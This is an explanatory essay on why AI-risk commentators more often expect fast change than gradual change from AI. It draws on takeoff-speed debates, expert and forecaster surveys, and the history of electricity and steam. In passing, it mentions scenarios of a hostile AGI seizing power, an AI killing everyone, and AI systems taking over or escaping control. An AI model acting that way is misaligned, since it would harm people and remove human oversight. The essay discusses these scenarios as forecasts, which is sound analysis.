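# Why the incremental view of AI's impact is rarer than the fast-change view among AI-risk commentators

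## What the incremental view and the fast-change view claim

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy and society fall roughly into two groups. People who hold the incremental view expect the effects to build up over decades, as those of electricity did, even if AI systems improve quickly. People who hold the fast-change view expect AI to transform the economy and society within a few years of reaching some level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can. Many also expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to follow soon after.

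Economists mostly hold the incremental view, unlike most people close to the AI industry. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses economist Tom Cunningham's chart of published forecasts. Economists almost uniformly put AI's effect on growth below 3 percent a year, while AI insiders put it much higher, in some cases near 30 percent. AI-risk commentators, the people who regularly write or speak in public about large-scale dangers from advanced AI, tend to side with the insiders. Explaining why requires first identifying who holds which view, which is harder than it seems.

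The two views differ on how much time will pass between the arrival of very capable AI and a very different world, not on when that AI will arrive. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and an unrecognisable economy by 2064 holds the fast-change view, while someone who expects AGI next year and a fairly ordinary 2040 holds the incremental view.

Whether people are hopeful or fearful about AI also doesn't determine which view they hold. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, divides expert opinion into "dominance", "extinction" and "replacement" doctrines. Believers in dominance and believers in extinction largely agree about the pace of change but disagree about control. The first group expects whoever builds superintelligence first to control it and be able to overpower everyone else, while the second expects nobody to control it. The replacement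 doctrine is the closest to the incremental view, because its adherents expect AI to take over many human tasks while states and markets continue in recognisable form. The two views match only loosely, though, since some adherents expect machines to do nearly all paid work.

### Capability, diffusion and effects

Arguments between the camps often go wrong because "AI progress" can refer to three things that move at different speeds. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests or trials. Diffusion is the spread of the technology into use, including the changes in work and organisation that its use requires. The third is the technology's effects on the world, such as higher output, lost jobs, new medicines or shifts in military power.

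AI capabilities can advance well before people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor give a small example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, had been out for nearly a year, but hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply only when the company released a version of ChatGPT that chose the model automatically.

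Effects can lag behind use in the same way. The researcher Tom Davidson built a growth model for the *Takeoff speeds report* in which physical equipment limits what thinking alone can achieve. If the stock of equipment and the level of technology stay fixed, even infinite AI labour raises output only about fourfold.

AI writers usually call the surge "takeoff", and Davidson distinguishes two kinds. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how long AI takes to go from a significant effect on the world to one on the scale of the industrial revolution. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety worries might keep advanced AI out of the economy and then ease over many decades, so that impact lagged behind capabilities. Regulation might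 also suppress nearly all economic effects until a hostile AGI seized power, and the world would then change more abruptly than the technology had.

Many holders of the incremental view accept that AI capabilities may advance rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known statement of the view, expect gradual impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) go further, saying that an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Lists of AI's abilities or blunders are therefore weak evidence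 for or against their view, and evidence about use and output counts for much more.

### Two meanings of "gradual"

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on a blog in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries, while Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI could suddenly pull ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to the research group AI Impacts, Bostrom called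 a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test for "slow" in a 2018 essay, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in a long online chat.

Christiano defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling must likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with 2 to 3 percent today.

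| Time for output to double | Growth per year | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2% | Current growth, according to Moll and Imas |
| About 24 years | 3% | Current world growth, according to Davidson |
| 15 years | 4.7% | A pace that Moll and Imas call "already" massive |
| 8 years | 9% | An early stage of Christiano's slow takeoff |
| 4 years | 19% | The doubling that makes a takeoff slow |
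| 1 year | 100% | The doubling that has to come later |

Christiano's *slow* takeoff is faster than the most dramatic of the three paths to 2030 that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They labelled that path "extreme". On it, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Christiano's takeoff almost reaches the range that people in this debate call explosive growth, which is roughly ten times the current rate, or 20 to 30 percent a year in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Because Christiano expected the whole process to take only a few years, it would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

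"Gradual" can mean continuous, with no jumps and a slightly weaker system before every powerful one. It can also mean slow, with decades for people to adjust. Christiano meant continuous, while economists mean slow. The *AI 2027* team, which wrote a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, also uses the continuous sense. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Narayanan and Kapoor, the team describes future progress as "continuous" but expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

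Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected to this ambiguity in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, arguing that readers will predictably hear "slow" as "a long way off". Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", which seem clearly better. A smooth takeoff might well finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout, not only near the end. Older texts may use "slow takeoff" in either sense, so the term alone doesn't show that an author is an incrementalist.

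### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Neither side of the 2021 exchange held the incremental view. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world almost as much. Rapid growth should therefore be visible well before superintelligence.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would matter much. He argued that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology might have less than 10 percent of the impact. For example, an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not simply fly 80 percent slower. Chimpanzees, similarly, share most of the human brain's design but cannot build spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness,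 whereas AI developers do select for it, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a modest change in design can unlock many abilities at once. On this point both relied on a single evolutionary episode, and it is hard to see how that episode could settle the disagreement.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5 percent a year until the day a powerful AI killed everyone. Part of the reasoning resembles an economist's case for slow diffusion. Yudkowsky argued that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Self-driving cars would similarly have to wait for officials to allow them on the roads. But Yudkowsky expected these barriers to hold only until some AI was capable enough to get around them.

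This makes economic output an awkward test for sorting commentators. Yudkowsky would look like an incrementalist if judged by his growth forecasts for any year before the catastrophe he expects, though few people expect a more violent change. Davidson uses GDP measures but concedes that dangerous capabilities may exist long before economic signs appear.

### Cotra's yardstick

In February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI development, suggested another measure in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the average human pace of the last 20 years or so, would then fit into one calendar year.

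She describes three scenarios. In the fast takeoff, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months. Physical technology barely changes during that time, but then technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive in months, weeks or days. In the slow takeoff, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines have taken over the physical side of making AI as well, including hardware production. That takes longer, and the physical world shows signs of acceleration before the fully automated scientist exists. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. In the third scenario, there is no takeoff. Automated science speeds up research modestly, or merely maintains a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

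By this measure, the slow takeoff belongs with the fast-change view, and only the picture without a takeoff is incremental. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, one participant calculated that ten years of growth at 20 percent would compress about 90 years of progress at the twentieth century's 2 percent. That is about nine ordinary years of progress per calendar year, and Christiano's 19 percent gives nearly the same figure. The conversion is rough because output and technology differ. In Cotra's fast takeoff, each calendar year would bring hundreds or thousands of ordinary years of progress.

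In a footnote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that she chose physical technology because it better shows how sudden the takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies. A graph of AI's cognitive abilities in the fast scenario, she says, would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029.

The risk depends partly on how large a lead in weapons a lead in AI brings. A country six months ahead in AI could impose its will on all the others if that put it centuries ahead in weapons, but probably not if it put it only a few months ahead. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about extinction now expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time to change the real world. A decade ago the two sides argued about when AGI would come. On her account, they now argue about when AI will change the real world.

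That is a suspicion, and Cotra offers no count of such people. Moll and Imas come close to the description, with their capabilities explosion and their 4 to 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor fit it badly, because they say in the joint Asterisk essay that they do not expect "strong AGI", which would learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, any time soon. They also agree that if such AI were both developed and deployed within a decade, things would not be normal at all. So at least some of the old disagreement about capability remains. Cotra also notes that people with the very shortest timelines often have a milder "AGI" in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is.

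### Placing a commentator

The philosopher Dan Williams has given a compact statement of the fast-change view as its adherents now hold it. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks it into three claims:

1. Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the resulting loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will dramatically speed up AI progress.
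2. The loop will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments challenge only the speed and scale. Sceptics can show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven or the transformation more drawn out without refuting the direction.

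The list also shows which step a given sceptic disputes. Moll and Imas dispute the step from capability to the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute an earlier one. They doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think the obstacles lie outside the AI system, where better technical design cannot remove them. *AI 2027* accepts the whole chain, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of the loop 2 to 10 years away. Williams's version is narrower than the general fast-change view because it requires all of this to be imminent. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and upheaval by 2064 would reject the first claim but still hold the fast-change view.

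Forecasts for the next couple of years are a poor way to tell the camps apart. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams compared notes in 2025 and looked for strong disagreements about the near term, but found none. Both thought the world of early 2029 would "probably still look basically like it does today". Three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. It is more useful to ask a commentator what the world would look like five years after AI could do nearly all the thinking that people do.

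## Who holds each view, according to surveys

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and then to forecast the US economy up to 2050. The median forecast in every group fell far short of what the fast-change view implies. The incremental view is therefore common among survey respondents. It is harder to establish that the view is rare among AI-risk commentators, because nobody seems to have surveyed them.

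### Forecasts that hold AI's abilities fixed

The sample consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 at AI companies and 25 at US think tanks), 38 superforecasters, who have a verified record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and the questions took eight hours on average. Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

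- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews scientific literature as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI is a real collaborator. It can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
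- **Rapid progress.** AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks. It shrinks years of research to months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability. According to the instructions, the scenarios described abilities, not adoption, which regulation or social norms might delay. The survey is unusually useful here because most published forecasts don't separate the two.

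On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, with 45 percent on slow and 12.6 percent on rapid, while the public gave rapid progress 18.1 percent. The AI experts barely differed from the economists, giving moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 62 percent against the economists' 61, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

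| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | Growth 2025–29 if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–49 | Growth 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are median forecasts of annual US GDP growth. Those for 2025–29 are close to the recent rate of 2.4 percent, although 2.5 percent is higher than most government and private forecasts.

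The last column bears most directly on the two views, because by 2045 extremely capable AI would have existed for some 15 years. At the AI experts' 5.3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 13 years, whereas even Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires a doubling in four. The economists also expected use to spread slowly. Even with rapid progress, they thought generative AI would assist 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, up from about 3 percent in 2024. They most often cited the long delay that followed earlier technologies such as electricity.

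An incremental view can still include large effects. The economists expected that, if progress is rapid, the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with AI accounting for about 10 million lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80 percent of the country's wealth, as they last did in 1939.

A minority also expects much more extreme change than the medians suggest. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for 2050, conditional on rapid progress, and found about a 14 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labour force. The upper end of the AI experts' pooled growth forecasts reached 10 percent a year, the cap the researchers had imposed, and some experts went well above it.

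GDP is an awkward measure here, as it was for Yudkowsky. Some economists named social collapse, war or existential risk from AI as possible drags on growth. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still mean much in a radically changed world, or that the United States would still exist. Such respondents seem to be a minority, since economists mostly wrote about adoption lags, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips in their explanations.

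The sample has limitations. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3 percent) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Only two of the 69 came from the group the researchers had classed as well-known, so the Institute's phrase "top economists" overstates their standing. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location changed little. The survey also displayed historical growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled forecasts towards those figures. However, Open Philanthropy, which published the report on explosive growth, funded the survey, so there is little reason to suspect the funder of wanting forecasts of modest growth.

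Perhaps the most important limitation is that the sample's AI experts were less bold than some people in the industry. Karger and colleagues concede that they may have missed people with the most extreme beliefs about AI's abilities. Though few of these people would appear in a random sample of AI company staff, they may make up a large part of the public debate.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

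A person's profession is a weak predictor of their forecast. The middle half of economists put the chance of slow progress between 17 and 60 percent, as did the middle half of AI experts. Across the survey, Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within groups than between them.

Tom Cunningham, an economist whose chart of published forecasts shows a wide gap between economists and AI insiders, concluded in October 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this reading, forecasters differ over how capable AI will become but roughly agree on how fast a given AI would spread and how well it could replace human work.

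Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance of the forecasts. Imagine picking one of the scenarios at random, using the probabilities that the economists gave, then picking an economist, and then picking a growth rate from that economist's range. Many such draws would produce a wide spread of growth rates. For the economists' forecasts, the spread has these sources:

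| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | To 2030 | To 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

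Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what will happen. Where they disagree with each other, it is almost entirely about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy. For growth to 2030, this disagreement is about 50 times as large as disagreement over AI's abilities. The AI experts' answers show the same pattern, and so do forecasts of employment, incomes and wealth inequality.

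Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose average growth is *m* without rapid progress and *m* + *D* with it. An economist who gives rapid progress a probability of *p* then expects growth of *m* + *pD*, so the variance due to disagreement about scenarios is *D*² times the variance of *p*. The published shares imply that *D* was only about one percentage point for the economists' 2030 forecasts. If they had expected rapid progress to add 20 points to growth, as some AI insiders do, the same disagreement about probabilities would have produced about 400 times as much variance.

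In an invented example from the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 8 and 6 percent if progress is rapid, and about 2 percent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and the other 10 percent. Differences between scenarios account for 89 percent of the total variance in this example, compared with 5 percent in the economists' real answers.

Arguments about AI's abilities matter little among people who think that even extremely capable AI would add only about a percentage point to growth, a belief that is more or less the incremental view itself. The finding does not show that these arguments are unimportant in general.

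The method also separates the two kinds of disagreement imperfectly. Respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast, so the researchers merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario. A dispute about which of those two will happen therefore counts as a dispute about economics. This probably makes little difference, because the economists' median growth forecasts to 2030 were 2.0 percent for slow progress and 2.6 percent for moderate. A harder problem is that two people may imagine quite different machines when they read the same description of rapid progress. Karger and colleagues doubt that this happened much, because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in the same direction, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

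Both conclusions can be right about different people. Cunningham compared published forecasts, each with its author's own assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add around 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth assumes limited near-term systems, while the models that produce explosive growth assume that AI automates both production and research. Karger and colleagues accept that such authors partly agree about the mechanisms and are assuming different AI capabilities. They held those capabilities fixed to see what disagreement remained. Their method better explains the spread among fairly typical experts, while Cunningham's explains more of the gap between Acemoglu and someone who expects 30 percent growth.

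A small piece of later evidence favours Karger and colleagues. In February 2026, another expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the original respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

That panel, known as LEAP, is an ongoing survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its questions in April and May 2026 covered when AGI would arrive and how important AI would be overall. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

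According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. These dates are late by the AI industry's standards, but a late date for AGI is compatible with both the incremental view and the fast-change view.

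The ratings of importance are more informative. They use forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, and agriculture at level 9. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, and another 35 percent to the two higher levels combined (24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10). The superforecasters gave almost the same figures.

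This makes the panel look less incremental than the growth forecasts do. Electricity took decades to reach its full importance, so even level 8 by 2040 would be quick, though an incrementalist could accept it. The experts gave about a one-in-three chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with the incremental view. They considered an impact like electricity's the single most likely outcome, but they were far from confident of it.

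Expectations had also risen since the panel first answered the question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rating rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. In 2025, superforecasters most often picked the credit-card level as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they most often picked the electricity level. Seventy-four percent of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer.

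These results all predate the second half of 2026, and the panel already seemed to be underestimating AI's abilities. The experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, but the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

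### A disputed question about scenarios

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, used the same three scenarios for 2030 as Karger and colleagues. The Institute initially reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. Critics pointed out that the question had instead asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality.

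A share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose slow progress should answer "30 percent" whether they are 51 percent or 99 percent sure of that figure. Likewise, an election candidate with a forecast vote share of 55 percent may be nearly certain to win. The Institute accepted the objection and reworded its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert thought 23 percent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario.

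Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario describes a great deal of progress, and that respondents had no slower option. The label may have led them to treat large advances as the minimum. One of the report's researchers replied that a "best match" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

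The complaint about the range of scenarios also applies to Karger and colleagues, so the 61 percent that economists gave to moderate or rapid progress deserves some caution. The economists' forecasts of growth given rapid progress are safer to rely on because they don't depend on how likely anyone thinks that scenario is, or on how the panel would vote.

### Surveys about worry and speed

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of US adults chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The poll measures whether people like the pace of AI development, which is easy to mistake for how much change they expect. Karger's survey did measure expectations, and its public sample expected the economy to grow by 2.4 percent a year.

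AI researchers have become uneasy too. More than half of those who answered a survey in late 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Again, this doesn't show what they expect to happen. A researcher might want a slowdown because they expect superintelligence within two years, or because they think schools and courts need decades to adapt to much weaker systems.

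Earlier surveys of AI researchers gave a calmer impression. Karger and colleagues cite one by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the threat to human existence was not their main concern. The answers depend heavily on the question, because asking for the probability of extinction makes everyone think about extinction, while an open question lets people raise whatever was already on their minds. Neither kind of question yields a forecast of how quickly AI will change the economy.

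Some groups outside the AI industry also expect AGI soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence shortly afterwards, although the sample is small.

In 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It describes a "real risk" that AI's abilities will accelerate beyond anyone's control. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, so senior people take the fast-change view seriously. But people sign petitions they agree with, so we can't infer from the number of signatures what other employees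 think. Signing also doesn't require holding the fast-change view. One signatory, Laura Weidinger, based her support on the possibility that AI will be "as transformational as electricity", which is the incrementalists' favourite comparison.

### The missing survey of AI-risk commentators

The closest thing to a poll of the people who lead the debate on AI risk is a survey of attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Fifty-nine attendees let the organisers publish their answers. Their median date for AGI was 2033, and the latest was 2045, five years before the median in the LEAP survey. The summit's definition of AGI was stricter than LEAP's in one respect, since it required AI to be able to automate more than 90 percent of all jobs, including physical ones.

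That gap is large, and it fits the impression that people who work on AI risk expect much faster progress than other experts. But the organisers told attendees to consider only whether automation would be feasible, so the answers leave out adoption, the step on which the two views disagree. The sample is also skewed. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and guessed that this group represented about 30 percent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

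Surveys of technical safety researchers do not show who holds each view either. In 2026 the research group CaML put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers and then consulted the wider community. CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking* lists topics ranging from tests of AI models to AGI's implications for animals, but not takeoff speed. CaML also called for research that tracks the field's disagreements more accurately.

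The claim that few AI-risk commentators hold the incremental view therefore rests on observation rather than measurement, though it has some support. In November 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected new predictions from several well-known commentators. Christiano now thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. But a roundup of prominent predictions is a poor substitute for a representative sample, and this one includes a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

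Insiders can also be wrong about what their own community believes. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results of AE Studio's survey of about 125 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly believed that most of their colleagues did.

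## The incremental case from the history of technology

Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected AI to spread slowly because electricity had. Narayanan and Kapoor develop that kind of history into a general theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to matter about as much as those did. They expect its effects to take decades because those effects depend on how people and institutions use AI after developers improve it. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

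### Methods, applications and adoption

The essay distinguishes two stages that come before diffusion, invention and innovation, and argues that each stage moves at its own speed. Invention is developing new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation is developing products that consumers and businesses can use. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives law firms as an example. The next language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and getting law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion.

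In his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan splits diffusion into two stages and gives each of the resulting four its own measure and its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | Measure | Some of the speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much the product helps | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
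| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A better model speeds up the first stage and perhaps the second, but does much less for the other two.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the modern methods behind chatbots. The essay's main explanation is that it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation.

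Its example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but did far worse in hospitals. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes an evaluation at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the tool missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for thousands who didn't. Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. If Epic is right, each hospital has to do its own calibration, which would itself slow diffusion. But the hospital was already using the tool before anyone had published an independent validation. The case is therefore good evidence that success in tests may not carry over to practice, but weaker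 evidence that institutions wait for proof before they adopt.

Slow adoption can also hold back capability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better software allowing more driving and more driving providing data to improve the software, but this took more than two decades. Developers couldn't safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road, so each round of the loop could be only somewhat larger than the last. Problems also arise on real streets that nobody thinks to simulate. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, mentions Waymo robotaxis that crowded into a parking lot at night and kept honking at one another. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn things that people don't yet know. Testing a drug or an economic policy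 means experimenting on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

Narayanan's main historical analogy is the electrification of factories. The standard account is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the Stanford economist Paul David. David was trying to explain why computers had spread through American offices without a visible effect on productivity, and pointed out that electricity had once been just as disappointing.

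Inventors produced a working light bulb in 1879, and the first central power stations opened soon after. By the turn of the century, only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to David's figures in *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*. Factory electrification reached the halfway point in about 1920, according to an online summary of the paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations opened.

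Factory design explains much of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and all the shafts kept turning even if only a few machines were in use. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with big motors but kept the shafts, the belts and the building, so they gained little beyond some energy savings.

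The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter, single-story factories, and repair one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant rebuilding a factory that still worked, which rarely made financial sense until the old plant wore out or electricity became much cheaper. Fast-growing industries electrified earlier because they were building new plants anyway. Engineers and managers also needed years of practice to learn what made a good electric factory.

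The gains were large when they came. In American manufacturing, total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s. David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account for about half of this increase, though this is a statistical association and the other half needs another explanation. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also attribute the surge to a new type of factory based on electric power, and identify manufacturing as the main source of faster productivity growth across the economy.

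On this analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else has replaced the steam engine and kept the shafts.

### Steam, computers and measured adoption lags

Steam took even longer to affect growth. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that until 1830 steam added only about 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870, when high-pressure engines had made steam power much cheaper. Crafts found that even at its peak, steam contributed less to growth than computers and communications technology later did.

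Computers also took less time than electricity to affect productivity. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, about 25 years after the first microprocessor and five years after David urged patience.

| Technology | Starting point | Largest effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity in US factories | Central power stations, early 1880s | 1920s | About 40 years |
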